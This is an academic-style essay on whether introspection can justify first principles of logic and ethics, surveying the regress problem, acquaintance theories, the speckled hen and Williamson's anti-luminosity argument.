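# Introspection and the Justification of First Principles in Logic and Ethics

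## The regress of reasons and the appeal to introspection

People justify a belief by giving a reason for it, and anyone can then ask for the reason behind that reason. Eventually people run out of reasons. A first principle of logic or ethics is a premise that other beliefs rest on and that nobody supports with a more basic premise. One of the oldest questions in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, is whether belief in such a premise is ever justified, meaning reasonable to hold and not merely held or merely true. A recurrent answer is that introspection, a careful look at one's own mind, may show that the premise deserves belief when no further premise is available.

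David Hume gives a short chain of this sort in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*. A man who is asked why he exercises says that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. The man is explaining his own ends, but a small change gives a moral version. Suppose someone says that a farmer should not leave a lame horse untreated. Their reason is that the horse is suffering, and this matters because suffering is bad. Asked why suffering is bad, most people have no further reason, and many would find the question odd. Hume thought that ultimate ends come from sentiment and that reason cannot account for them, which would make the last link a fact about the person answering.

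A chain of reasons can end in logic just as quickly. Suppose a clerk decides that one of two ledger entries is wrong because one shows a bill paid on Monday and the other shows the same bill still unpaid on Tuesday. The entries can't both be right, because the firm would then have paid the bill and not have paid it. That can't be, because no statement is true together with its negation, which is the law of non-contradiction. In a passage of the *Metaphysics* that Klein quotes at length in *Infinitism*, Aristotle complains that people who want to go on from such a point are looking for reasons where there are none to give, since demonstrations have to start from something that is not a demonstration.

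### The argument from regress

The worry behind both chains is general, and it fits into a few steps.

1. Suppose that a belief is justified only if a further justified belief supports it.
2. The chain of support behind any justified belief must then run on without end, come back round to a belief already in it, or stop at a belief that nothing supports.
3. Nobody can work through an endless chain.
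4. A belief cannot lend support to itself, so a circle adds nothing.
5. A belief that nothing supports is, by step 1, unjustified, and has no justification to pass on.
6. So, if step 1 is right, no belief is justified.

Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, described two schools that accepted the equivalent of step 1 for knowledge, that one knows only what one can demonstrate. One school concluded that nobody knows anything in the strict sense, because proofs either go on forever or stop at premises that people merely suppose. The other school allowed circular proofs. Aristotle agreed that no one can traverse an infinite series, but he also rejected circular proof. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. In a circular proof, C is A, so the proof establishes only that if A is so, then A is so, and one can prove anything that way. Aristotle himself rejected step 1, holding that the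 regress ends in "immediate" premises, which a person knows without proof.

Some five centuries later, Sextus Empiricus recorded in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* how the Greek sceptics used the same ideas. He lists five "modes" for bringing an opponent to suspend judgement, including the endless regress, the circle and the "hypothesis", a starting point that the opponent assumes without proof. His case against the hypothesis applies most strongly to first principles. He argues that if one person may assume something without proof, another may assume the opposite with equal right. He adds that if assuming is an acceptable way to get a premise, one could assume the conclusion directly and skip the argument.

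Machuca (2015) points out in *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* that none of these three modes is enough on its own. They work together, because a thinker who escapes one falls into another. Philosophers now call the combination Agrippa's trilemma, after the sceptic traditionally credited with the modes, and Jakob Friedrich Fries later proposed a rival trilemma that includes a psychological option. Sextus also lists disagreement among his modes, and Machuca gives it more weight than some readers do. When someone equally well informed rejects a belief of mine, that is some evidence that I am wrong, even before anyone raises a regress.

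### Two conditions on inference

Step 1 treats support as a single thing. The epistemologist Richard Fumerton splits it in two with what he calls the Principle of Inferential Justification. A person has a justified belief in P on the basis of evidence E only if

- (1) the person is justified in believing E, and
- (2) the person is justified in believing that E makes P probable, where entailment counts as the limiting case.

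The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* discusses a palm reader who tells Fred that he will die soon because the "life line" on his palm is short. If she never looked at his hand and is guessing about the line, she fails clause (1). If she did look and the line is short, she still fails clause (2), because she has no reason to think that lines on palms have anything to do with length of life. The entry adds that her prediction would look just as unreasonable if palm lines did, by some fluke, predict length of life and she did not know it, so her failure cannot be put down to the fact that they predict nothing.

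If all justification comes by inference, each clause starts its own regress. By clause (1), a justified belief in P requires a justified belief in E1, which requires one in E2, and so on without end. By clause (2), the palm reader must also be justified in believing that E1 makes P probable. She must infer this from some F1, and F1 from F2, and so on. She must also be justified in believing that F1 makes it probable that E1 makes P probable, and must infer this from some G1. Since every inference requires a further belief of this kind, clause (2) adds infinitely many endless chains to the one from clause (1).

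Few philosophers dispute clause (1), though Murphy (2015), in *Justified Belief from Unjustified Belief*, offers a counterexample and favours a more permissive rule. Clause (2) is more disputed. Huemer (2002), in *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification*, argues that it confuses levels and leads to scepticism about inference in general. In his view it is enough that E makes P probable, and the palm reader lacks justification because her evidence is worthless. But suppose someone sees Fred drink hemlock and predicts his death on a mere hunch that hemlock is poisonous. The prediction still looks unjustified, even though hemlock really is poisonous.

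Fumerton himself warns in *The Epistemic Role of Testimony* that such cases are less decisive than they seem, because everyday reasoners leave premises out. An astrologer surely assumes, without saying so, that planets and human lives are correlated, and he may fail clause (1) because he has no justification for this premise. The hemlock case seems open to the same explanation. Fumerton still keeps clause (2) because of deductive cases, in which someone who infers C from E without seeing that E entails C has no inferential knowledge of C.

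If he is right about deduction, a reasoner needs some grasp of logical principles at every link in a chain of reasons, not only at the end. Lewis Carroll illustrated this difficulty with a story about Achilles and a tortoise. Hasan notes in *The Structure of Justification* that the second regress is still avoidable, because a person might just see that E supports P without inferring it from anything else.

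### Foundations, webs and endless chains

Foundationalists reject step 1. In *Can Foundationalism Solve the Regress Problem?*, Smithies (2014) defines foundationalism as the view that some beliefs have a justification that does not depend on the justification of any other belief, and that all other justified beliefs depend on these. A foundational belief need not be certain or immune to revision. The main difficulty is explaining why a chain may stop at one belief and not at another. Klein asks whether the feature that is supposed to qualify a belief as a stopping point makes the belief more likely to be true. If it does not, the stopping point is arbitrary, as it would be if beliefs counted as foundational because they were formed on a Wednesday. But a foundationalist who answers "yes" has given a further reason for the belief, so the chain has not stopped. William Alston replies that a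 belief can be justified without anyone being justified in believing that it is. Klein grants the distinction but still thinks that a person who understands the question and cannot answer it has lost some of their entitlement to keep the belief.

Coherentists hold that justification belongs to a whole web of beliefs rather than a chain. A single belief is justified by fitting in with the rest, through relations of explanation, probability and entailment. But a web can be perfectly coherent and have no contact with anything outside it. Smithies borrows an example from Ernest Sosa in which a man believes that he has a splitting headache and that a cube of coal lies in front of him, while in fact his head feels fine and his visual experience is of a round white snowball. His beliefs may cohere as well as anyone's, but they are plainly unreasonable, and a theory that considers only relations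 among beliefs cannot explain why. Coherentists can include experience alongside beliefs, but Smithies doubts that they have a good motive for giving it only a partial role.

Infinitists accept the endless chain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, almost nobody defended this position before Peter Klein in 1998. Klein answers Aristotle's point about finite minds by saying that nobody has to recite the whole series. Further reasons must be available, and the believer must produce as many as the situation calls for. People can in fact readily answer many questions they have never considered. Most, to take Hasan's example, have never considered whether bananas are carburettors but would deny it at once. Hasan's more serious objection concerns truth. If one unsupported belief gives no reason to think that its consequences are true, an infinite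 string of them seems to do no better, and with enough ingenuity one could construct a string for the opposite conclusion too. Klein replies that giving reasons creates a kind of justification that the reasons need not already possess. On his account there are no first principles in the strict sense, and "Suffering is bad" is only where people usually stop asking for reasons.

Even if webs and endless chains of reasons are hopeless, the regress argument establishes only a conditional: if any belief is justified, then some belief is justified without support from others. A sceptic can accept this and deny that any belief is justified, so the argument does not establish foundationalism by itself. Aristotle gets foundations out of it because he assumes that people know things, and Hasan's version includes "some beliefs are justified" as a separate premise, which nearly everyone will grant. Even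 with that premise, the argument does not show which beliefs are foundational, and it gives no special standing to the law of non-contradiction or the badness of suffering.

James Pryor prefers to argue from examples, because an argument by elimination is only as good as its case against the options it rejects. A person with a headache is justified in believing that she has one, and her justification does not seem to depend on any other proposition. Hasan adds examples that, unlike the headache belief, are not about the believer's own state, such as that two marbles are twice as many as one and that triangles are trilateral. Smithies thinks the case for foundational justification is most compelling for introspective beliefs, but first principles are not introspective beliefs.

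### Introspection and what resembles it

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind that nobody else can use to learn about it. Philosophers disagree about how it works, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) finds broad agreement on three minimal conditions: it yields beliefs about the mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on there now or was a moment ago. Noticing one's angry face in a mirror does not count, since a bystander could learn of the anger in the same way. Knowing that one was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk does not count either, because the thought is not recent enough.

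Rational insight, unlike introspection, is the supposed capacity to see that a proposition is true by understanding it. Someone working out why a triangle must have three sides may seem to be looking inward, but they are learning about triangles. By introspection they could learn only that they find the proposition obvious or cannot bring themselves to doubt it. Philosophers dispute whether rational insight exists, and the trust we place in people's reports of their headaches does not support a defence of first principles that relies on it.

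A subtler confusion involves a procedure that the philosopher Gareth Evans described in 1982. When a woman is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she considers armies, alliances and governments, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. She then reports her verdict as her belief. Philosophers call beliefs "transparent" because she finds out what she believes by looking at the world. Alex Byrne has since turned the procedure into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p.

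Some philosophers, including Fred Dretske, count this procedure as introspection. Others do not, because it need not detect a state that already existed. For first principles, the label matters less than the order of the steps, which begin with a judgment about p and end with a report about oneself. Dretske, writing about perception, noticed that the report can be true even if the judgment is wrong. If the woman has misjudged the alliances, it is still true that she expects a war. So she cannot reverse the procedure and get evidence for p from "I believe that p", because she had already used whatever evidence she had in judging that p.

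The same gap exists for seemings. A seeming is the state of something's appearing true to a person, and it can differ from what the person believes. In a familiar illusion, two lines go on looking unequal to someone who knows that they match. "It seems to me that suffering is bad" and "I believe that suffering is bad" are both statements about the speaker, whereas "Suffering is bad" is a statement about suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on foundationalism notes that a person's belief that she believes it is raining can be justified whether or not her belief about the rain is. On Machuca's reading, Sextus makes a policy of reporting how things appear to him without affirming that they are so. A sceptic of that kind can grant every introspective report that a moralist or a logician makes and still suspend judgement about ethics and logic.

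Phenomenal conservatives try to close the gap by holding that an appearance is itself some justification for believing what appears, so long as there is no reason for doubt. On this view, the person need not introspect the appearance. Hasan asks why an appearance that p should count in favour of p when a bare belief that p does not. Moretti, in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, argues that people's reflective awareness of their appearances leaves the view open to sceptical challenge. If he is right, introspecting an appearance may weaken its support for the belief.

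Alternatively, one can use the introspective report as a premise: it seems to me that p; what seems so to me is generally so; therefore p. Smithies sets out an argument of this form for the belief that one has hands. But the thinker then needs a reason to think that her seemings correlate with the truth about logic or ethics, just as the palm reader needed a reason to think that lines correlate with lifespans. Whether her seemings correlate with the truth is not a fact about her present state of mind.

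Justifying a first principle by introspection therefore raises three questions. What does the person find by introspecting? Does that support the principle itself, or only the claim that they believe it? And can they show by introspection that this is a good place to stop giving reasons, in a way that someone who stopped at the opposite principle could not copy?

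## What one can know of one's own thoughts and sensations

If introspection can justify any belief, it should justify beliefs about what one is thinking and feeling right now. René Descartes started there. In the *Meditations* (1641) he supposed that a powerful demon was deceiving him about the sky, the earth and his own body, and he looked for something it could not deceive him about. He concluded that it could not deceive him into wrongly believing that he was thinking, because only someone who thinks can be deceived. Philosophers call this argument the cogito, from the Latin for "I think". Augustine had made a similar argument some twelve centuries earlier.

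### Thoughts that make themselves true

The thought "I am thinking" is true whenever someone has it, because having a thought is a case of thinking. Descartes's certainty therefore did not depend on how carefully he had examined his mind. A drowsy person who has the same thought without paying attention to it is just as surely right. Similarly, anyone who says "I am speaking" aloud is speaking. Hume reported that when he looked into himself he found only particular impressions and never a self that had them, which can seem to cast doubt on the "I" in "I am thinking". Howell (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, defends both Hume's observation and Descartes's certainty and tries to reconcile them. If Howell is right, the certainty does not depend on finding a thinker by introspection.

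In 1988 the philosopher Tyler Burge extended the point to thoughts with a definite content. Suppose a man judges that he is thinking of a banana. He has to think of a banana to make that judgment, so the judgment contains the thought it reports. In a passage reproduced by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge writes that the thought is "thought and thought about in the same mental act". A witness to a robbery can be wrong because something may interfere between the robbery and the report. Nothing can interfere between the man's judgment and his thought of a banana, because the two are not separate in this way.

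Burge later added some judgments that go beyond having a thought in mind. Borgoni (2016), in *Basic self-knowledge and transparency*, gives the example "I hereby judge that Los Angeles is at the same latitude as North Africa". The word "hereby" makes the thought an act of judging, just as "I hereby promise" makes a promise. Thinking "I believe that my brother will recover" does not make it true in this way. A belief is a standing state that persists while one sleeps, and a man who sincerely ascribes this one to himself may have given up hope weeks ago. Similarly, thinking "I am afraid of that dog" does not produce fear, and "I was thinking of a banana a moment ago" depends on memory.

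A guarantee that a judgment is true may also not be enough to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* notes that an infallible judgment is not obviously knowledge, because the person also seems to need some warrant for it. Burge answers that people have an "entitlement" to such judgments, a sort of default right. He connects this with critical reasoning, since someone who reviews her beliefs, dropping one and keeping another, has to know which beliefs she has. People do reason critically, so they must have some knowledge of their own attitudes. A sceptic could question whether anyone reasons in this way. But even if the argument succeeds, it only entitles people to say what their beliefs are, and they still have to work out whether those beliefs are true.

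### Four kinds of privilege

Philosophers have credited self-knowledge with several kinds of perfection, which are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four. Let P be a statement in which a person ascribes a mental state to herself, such as "I am in pain".

- Her judgment that P is *infallible* if she cannot make it while P is false.
- It is *indubitable* if she cannot make it and doubt P.
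- It is *incorrigible* if, once she makes it, nobody else can show that P is false.
- Her state is *self-intimating* if she cannot be in it without judging that she is.

These properties do not always occur together. The judgment "I am thinking" is infallible, but thinking is not self-intimating, since a chess player absorbed in a position is thinking and may make no judgment about herself. A judgment can also be incorrigible and mistaken. Suppose a man concludes, after careful thought, that he is in severe pain, although he looks relaxed and a brain scan shows none of the usual activity. On a view that Richard Rorty made well known, nobody else could rationally overrule him. He might still be wrong, even if no one could prove it. Indubitability concerns what a person is able to doubt, and someone might be unable to doubt something false.

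First principles can have infallibility too easily to benefit from it, even though it sounds like the most valuable of the four. Suppose we call a belief infallible whenever someone's holding it entails that it is true. Because a necessary truth is true whatever happens, anything entails it, including the fact that someone believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the awkward consequence that a belief in a necessary truth is infallible even when the believer can barely understand it. Someone who guesses that 4,099 is prime has an infallible belief, because 4,099 is necessarily prime.

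If the law of non-contradiction is a necessary truth, everyone who accepts it has an infallible belief in the same sense. If basic moral truths are necessary too, whichever side is right about whether suffering is bad also has an infallible belief. Neither side can use this to support its view, because it would first have to show that it is right. The cogito is different because thinking it explains why it is true, whereas believing the law of non-contradiction doesn't make it true, unless logic is somehow a product of the mind.

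Burge's self-verifying judgments do not help here either. Anyone who sincerely thinks "I hereby judge that contradictions are impossible" is right about what she judges. But some philosophers hold that a few contradictions are true, and they can think "I hereby judge that some contradictions are true" with the same guarantee. The guarantee comes from the act of judging, whatever the content, so it cannot favour one content over another. The same goes for "I hereby judge that suffering is bad".

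A few other contingent beliefs share the cogito's guarantee, such as "I exist" and "someone has beliefs". Beyond these, uncontroversial examples are hard to find. A. J. Ayer argued that where a belief and the fact it concerns are two separate states of affairs, it is logically possible for the belief to occur without the fact. Even the step from "I think" to "I exist" seems to need some logic. Descartes denied relying on a syllogism and said he recognised the connection by a simple intuition of the mind. Such an intuition looks more like rational insight than introspection, and a person who doubted all logical connections could not infer the second statement from the first.

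### Acquaintance and the Sellarsian dilemma

Judging that one has a headache does not give one a headache, so the judgment is not self-verifying as the cogito is. Yet a person with a headache hardly needs evidence for it. Bertrand Russell held that people are *acquainted* with such things, meaning that they are directly aware of them as present to the mind. Acquaintance theorists tend to regard the relation as too basic to define, but they can illustrate it by contrasting it with its absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone in pain who becomes engrossed in a conversation. It is tempting to say that her pain continued for a while without her being aware of it. If so, she lost acquaintance with her pain.

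Acquaintance with a fact may not be enough to justify a belief about it. Suppose that a man is looking at a patch of fuchsia and believes, correctly, that the colour he is experiencing is fuchsia. He is hopeless at naming shades, however, and his belief is little better than a lucky guess. Richard Fumerton therefore requires more. On his theory, a person who has the thought that P is justified in believing it without inference when she is acquainted with

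1. the fact that P,
2. the thought that P, and
3. the correspondence between the thought and the fact.

The man with the fuchsia patch lacks (3). This requirement resembles clause (2) of Fumerton's principle about inference, which requires a person to be justified in believing that her evidence supports her conclusion. But acquaintance with a correspondence is not a further belief, so it should not start another regress.

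Laurence BonJour, then a coherentist, attacked theories of this kind in 1978 and 1985 with an argument that draws on Wilfrid Sellars and is known as the Sellarsian dilemma. If a woman believes that she has a headache, for example, the question is what her direct awareness of the headache consists in.

On one horn, the awareness involves concepts or the acceptance of a proposition. She is aware *that* her head aches, and so she classifies the sensation as an ache. This awareness could support her belief, because the belief might follow from its content. But a person can classify something well or badly, with or without good reason, so the classification needs its own justification and the regress continues.

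On the other horn, the awareness involves no concepts and no proposition. She just feels the ache. The awareness then needs no justification, since nobody can feel an ache unreasonably. But it is also hard to see how the awareness could be a reason to believe one proposition rather than another, because it does not present anything as being the case.

Fumerton accepts the second horn for any single act of acquaintance. Being acquainted with an ache, or with a thought, does not justify anything by itself. But he thinks a combination of such acts can. When the thought, the ache and the fit between them are all present to the woman's mind, so is everything that makes her thought true, and he sees nothing more that she could need to be justified. BonJour later accepted foundationalism and defended a similar reply. In his version, having a conscious experience involves being aware of its content,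 and a person can compare a description with that content directly.

Acquaintance with correspondence might be compared to what happens when a decorator holds a paint card against a wall. Neither the card nor the wall proves anything, but she can see that they match. The difficulty is that seeing *that* they match looks like a judgment. If acquaintance with correspondence is a judgment, it belongs on the first horn of the dilemma. If it is not, a person could presumably be acquainted with the correspondence and still fail to realise that her thought is true. Michael Bergmann presses a worry of this kind, arguing that even acquaintance with all three items gives a person no assurance from her own point of view unless she also has a justified belief that the relations hold, and this belief would restart the regress. Ali Hasan replies that acquaintance can change how things stand from her point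 of view without any such belief. They disagree over whether a state that is less than a judgment can still make a judgment reasonable, and the dilemma by itself does not rule this out.

Other theorists try to recover the cogito's guarantee of truth. Timothy McGrew holds that a person can pick out an experience by attending to it and form the belief "I am experiencing *this*". Since the experience itself fixes what "this" refers to, the belief cannot be false. But as Ernest Sosa and others have complained, the belief contains almost no information. It does not classify the experience as an ache or as a shade of red, and it is unclear how anyone could get from it to a belief that does.

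### The speckled hen

A puzzle about a hen challenges both the acquaintance theory and its replies. Roderick Chisholm published it in 1942 and credited it to Gilbert Ryle, who had raised it in discussion with Ayer. Someone glances at a hen that has 48 speckles on the side facing her, all in plain view. Her visual experience, let us suppose, also contains 48 speckles. She is acquainted with that experience as directly as she could be with any other. Yet if she believes that it contains 48 speckles, she is guessing. Had there been three, she could have told at a glance, and her belief would have been justified. The puzzle is why the two cases differ.

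Ayer proposed that the visual experience of a speckled hen contains many speckles but no particular number of them. This may be right about a blurred glimpse. It is less convincing when every speckle is distinct, and anyone who accepts it must also explain why an experience of three speckles does have a definite number.

Sosa has used the hen to sharpen the Sellarsian dilemma by distinguishing two senses of "awareness". A person is *experientially* aware of everything in her experience simply by having it, and in this sense she is aware of the 48 speckles as well as the three. She is aware in the *noticing* sense only if she registers that the experience has some feature. Experiential awareness cannot justify her belief that there are three speckles, or a belief that there are 48 would be justified too. But noticing that there are three speckles is already a kind of judgment, which is what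 the theorist was supposed to explain. Sosa's own explanation of the difference is that people can reliably recognise three items at a glance but not 48.

If Sosa is right, even a simple belief about one's present experience is justified partly by a fact that introspection does not reveal. A person can tell by introspection that she feels sure there are three speckles, but she has to check her past judgments by counting to learn that this feeling is reliable with three speckles and unreliable with 48.

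Fumerton can answer with his third condition. With three speckles, the woman can hold the thought and the experience together and be acquainted with the fit between them, but with 48 she may have both without being acquainted with the fit. BonJour's later view allows a similar answer, since the woman cannot compare the description "48 speckles" with her experience in a single act of attention. Richard Feldman appeals to concepts instead. People can recognise three-speckledness as a pattern, as they recognise a face, but most of us have no such concept for 48.

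These answers are consistent, and Ted Poston has defended Fumerton's at some length. A critic will say that they describe the difference without explaining it, since "she is acquainted with the fit" may be only another way of saying that she can tell. An acquaintance theorist can reply that human attention has limits and that psychology explains what those limits are. On this reply, a person's reliability with small numbers accompanies her justification but is not part of it. I doubt that the example can settle whether the critic or the acquaintance theorist is right, because ordinary people who can grasp the fit can also get the number right, and those who lack one ability lack the other.

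Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, accepts the result that others wanted to avoid. If the woman's visual experience really represents the hen as having 48 speckles, then she *has* justification to believe that it has 48. She cannot use it, because her beliefs are not sensitive enough to the difference between this experience and similar ones. He thinks a more realistic case is a precise shade of red that she sees but cannot tell from the shades on either side. She has "propositional" justification, which is justification for believing the proposition, but not "doxastic" justification, which requires a belief properly based on it. This removes the puzzle, but it requires accepting that a person can have a good justification that is of no practical use to her.

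Acquaintance with one's own thoughts and sensations is not enough to justify a first principle of logic or ethics. In logic, the relevant facts would have to be relations among properties or propositions. Russell thought that people are acquainted with universals as well as with their own sensations, but acquaintance with universals, if it exists, is a form of rational insight and not a way of learning about one's own mind. Acquaintance seems more promising in ethics, since someone in agony may say that she is acquainted with how bad the pain is just as directly as with the pain itself. Even if she is, she has learned only that this pain is bad now, and perhaps only that it is bad for her. "Suffering is bad" also covers the suffering of strangers and animals, with which she has no acquaintance, so she would need a further premise that her own pain cannot provide.

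### A morning of slowly ceasing to feel cold

The speckled hen example concerns fine detail, but Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a person cannot always tell even whether she is cold or in pain. He calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. Many philosophers have assumed that feeling cold is luminous.

Srinivasan (2013) states the argument clearly in *Are We Luminous?*. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she knows it. Srinivasan divides the morning into moments one millisecond apart, from *t*₀ at dawn to *t*ₙ at noon. If dawn comes at six, there are more than 21 million steps. The woman notices no change from one moment to the next. The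 argument has the following premises.

- **LUM** (luminosity): if she feels cold at *t*ᵢ, then she knows at *t*ᵢ that she feels cold.
- **MAR** (margin for error): if she knows at *t*ᵢ that she feels cold, then she feels cold at *t*ᵢ₊₁.
- **BEG**: she feels cold at *t*₀.
- **END**: she does not feel cold at *t*ₙ.

She feels cold at *t*₀ (BEG), so she knows at *t*₀ that she feels cold (LUM), and therefore she feels cold at *t*₁ (MAR). Repeating these two steps until noon shows that she feels cold at *t*ₙ, which contradicts END. BEG and END are stipulated in the example, so LUM or MAR must be false. Williamson keeps MAR and concludes that she can feel cold without being in a position to know it.

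Williamson defends MAR by appealing to the idea that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that one could not easily have been wrong. Srinivasan illustrates this with a prankster who has put a screen outside a window and projects an image of rain onto it. It happens to be raining, so the person at the window has a true belief. But she would have believed the same if the rain had just stopped, so she does not know that it is raining. Similarly, a millisecond after the last moment at which the woman feels cold, her sensation is almost exactly the same. If she could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold, her belief at that last moment was not safe either.

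Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, objects that the argument uses the wrong form of the safety rule. One version requires that what a person knows be *true* in all very similar cases. This yields MAR at once, but it is far too strong. I can know that a leaf is green even though it might easily have been brown, because in that case I would have believed it was brown. A better version requires only that the person not *falsely believe* it in any similar case. This version does not yield MAR if the woman stops believing that she feels cold the moment she stops feeling cold. Weatherson suggests this could happen because the feeling and the belief might be the same brain state.

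Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, argues that no way of filling the gap is acceptable. One could add the premise that if she believes she feels cold at one moment, she still believes it a millisecond later. But this is the premise of a sorites paradox, like the claim that losing one hair never makes a man bald. Applied repeatedly, it implies that she still believes at noon that she feels cold. Alternatively, one could claim that at some point she stops feeling cold before she stops believing that she does. Many defenders of luminosity deny this, because they think feeling and belief are so closely bound together that a person who has reflected fully cannot believe she feels cold unless she does. Assuming that they are mistaken begs the question.

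Srinivasan replies that MAR needs much less. It only requires a *possible* case, very similar to the actual one, in which the woman's sensations are as they are a millisecond later and she still believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan bases this on the modest claim that people who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in very similar situations. A person who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks "that's a lot of marbles" has some disposition to think the same of a jar with 999. Even if the woman in fact stops believing that she feels cold at precisely the right moment, she could easily have continued, and that possibility is enough to make her earlier belief unsafe.

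This does not work if feeling cold and believing that one feels cold necessarily occur together, because the sort of case Srinivasan needs is then impossible. Williamson has a stricter rule for this situation, which is that one knows something only if there is no very similar case where it is false and one is almost as confident of it. When the woman's confidence slips from just enough for belief to just too little, she no longer feels cold but is still nearly as confident as before that she does.

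Berker thinks the stricter rule is wrong. He imagines measuring feelings of cold in "freezons", which fall from 50 at dawn to −50 at noon, while the subject's confidence that she feels cold falls in exact proportion from 1 to 0. Suppose she believes whatever she is more than 0.8 confident of, and feels cold whenever the level is above 30 freezons. Her confidence crosses 0.8 exactly when her sensation crosses 30, so her beliefs are never wrong. It seems perverse to call them unreliable just because her confidence falls gradually. No physical thermometer or warning light changes state with perfect abruptness either, and we still rely on them.

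Srinivasan doubts that this subject is as well calibrated as she looks. Henry watches a glass fill, and his confidence that it is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. He is a poor judge, because he is still 20 per cent confident that the glass is at least half full when it is plainly only a fifth full. Srinivasan then considers a better judge, Henrietta, who watches a glass drain. Henrietta's confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway mark, then climbs steeply and reaches 80 per cent, the threshold for belief, exactly at halfway. A moment earlier she was 79 per cent confident of a falsehood and had some tendency to act on it. Srinivasan thinks this undermines Henrietta's claim to know when the glass reaches halfway. Others may feel that Henrietta is about as good a judge as anyone could be, and that she does know.

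Williamson's argument remains in dispute. Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, holds that no one, including Srinivasan, has yet produced a successful version. Ramachandran, in *Anti-luminosity*, agrees that Williamson's argument fails but offers a different refutation of the claim that one always knows whether one feels cold. Jenkins argues that Williamson's argument applies only to mental *states* and does not rule out luminous events, such as acts of judging. If so, judgments of Burge's kind could still be luminous. Srinivasan allows that creatures whose confidence dropped suddenly at the right moment could be luminous, but she sees little reason to think that we are such creatures.

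Even if Williamson's argument succeeds, it applies only to knowledge. Berker points out that a false belief can be justified, so justification cannot require safety, and no parallel proof shows that a person who feels cold may lack justification for believing it. Foundationalists about justification can therefore accept everything Williamson says about the cold morning.

Another application of the argument is a greater threat to them. Williamson applies it to the condition of its being *rational* to believe something, which bears directly on whether a thinker can tell that she has reached a good place to stop. A student might once have understood why a logical law holds, but over many years his grasp of it might decay until he is only repeating a formula. At some stage, presumably, it stops being rational for him to accept the law without further reason. If Williamson is right, then at some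 times near that point it is still rational, but the student is in no position to know that it is. Berker replies, as he did about cold, that a person who has reflected as fully as possible may be unable to be mistaken about what it is rational for her to believe. Many philosophers find this plausible, but it is a substantial claim about rationality, and the student could not establish it by examining his own state of mind.

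### Mistakes about current experience

Williamson's argument concerns borderline moments, and it is compatible with people being right about their experience nearly all the time. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that they are. In *Perplexities of Consciousness* (2011) he argues that people are prone to ignorance and error about quite general features of their own current experience. (Whether people know what *caused* their judgments is a different question, on which psychologists have run many experiments.)

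Peripheral vision is one of his examples, and Daniel Dennett and Susan Blackmore have used it too. They think most people have the impression of a broad, stable, clear field of view. They argue that people actually experience clarity only in a small area of one or two degrees, which moves about rapidly with the eyes. One can test this by looking straight ahead while someone brings a playing card in from the side. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before one can name it. The test measures only what one can make out, and a defender of introspection might insist that the edges could still look clear. But most people who try it are surprised, which they would hardly be if they had known all along how blurred the edges were.

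Another example is whether one constantly feels one's feet in one's shoes, even when attending to something else. Some people say that they obviously do, others say that they don't, and others are unsure. Schwitzgebel thinks that at least some of them must be mistaken. They could all be right if their experiences differ, but that seems less likely when people with similar nervous systems disagree so sharply about something so ordinary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trained observers in early introspective psychology also could not agree on whether there is thought without imagery, and the dispute helped to discredit their method.

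They did better on other questions, such as how the experience of colour varies in hue, saturation and lightness. Some direct evidence also suggests that people can report simple trains of thought accurately. In a 1978 study by Hamilton and Sanford, people judged whether pairs of letters such as MO or RP were in alphabetical order and then described how they had done it. When they said that the answer had come automatically, they had responded quickly, however far apart the letters were. When they said that they had run through the alphabet from one letter to the other, their response times matched the length of the run. Checks like this are rare, because researchers have no accepted measure of experience that they would trust over a person's own report. So it is hard to say how unreliable introspection is overall. It seems to be more accurate on definite questions about the last few seconds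 than on the general character of experience.

Schwitzgebel concludes that Descartes "had it quite backward" when he held that we know the mind better than the outside world. He adds that we may be wrong even about something as simple as a present experience of red. If a person can dream that she sees a fire, she can also, in a delirium, judge that she is having a reddish experience when she is having none. People with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but believe they can see, seem to be an actual case of this error.

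Smithies grants, for the sake of argument, that introspective beliefs are as unreliable as Schwitzgebel thinks, but he denies that this puts introspection on a par with perception. To defend this position, he distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A person makes a *brute error* when she bases her belief properly on good evidence and is still wrong, as when she trusts a flawless hallucination. She makes a *basing error* when her evidence supports the right belief but she fails to follow it. Smithies claims that perception is subject to both kinds of error, but introspection only to basing errors.

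In his example of a hazing ritual, the initiates threaten a newcomer with a red-hot poker and then touch his neck with an ice cube, and for a moment he believes that he feels burning heat. On Smithies's theory, an experience itself justifies the belief that one is having it, so a person has introspective justification for believing that he has a certain experience if and only if he has it. The newcomer has a sensation of cold, so he has justification for believing that his neck feels cold. Fear leads him to believe that it feels hot instead. We do not blame him, but by ideal standards this belief is unjustified.

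It seems odd to say that only one side in the dispute about the shoes has justification for its view when both have considered the question equally carefully. Smithies answers this obvious objection with the distinction he applied to the hen. One side may have justification for its claim but be unable to base a belief on that justification, because human beings are not sensitive enough to their own experience. By ordinary standards, which make allowances for this limitation, both sides might do best to suspend judgment. Smithies also considers whether evidence that introspection is unreliable removes the justification introspection provides. He is inclined to say that such evidence only prevents people from using that justification.

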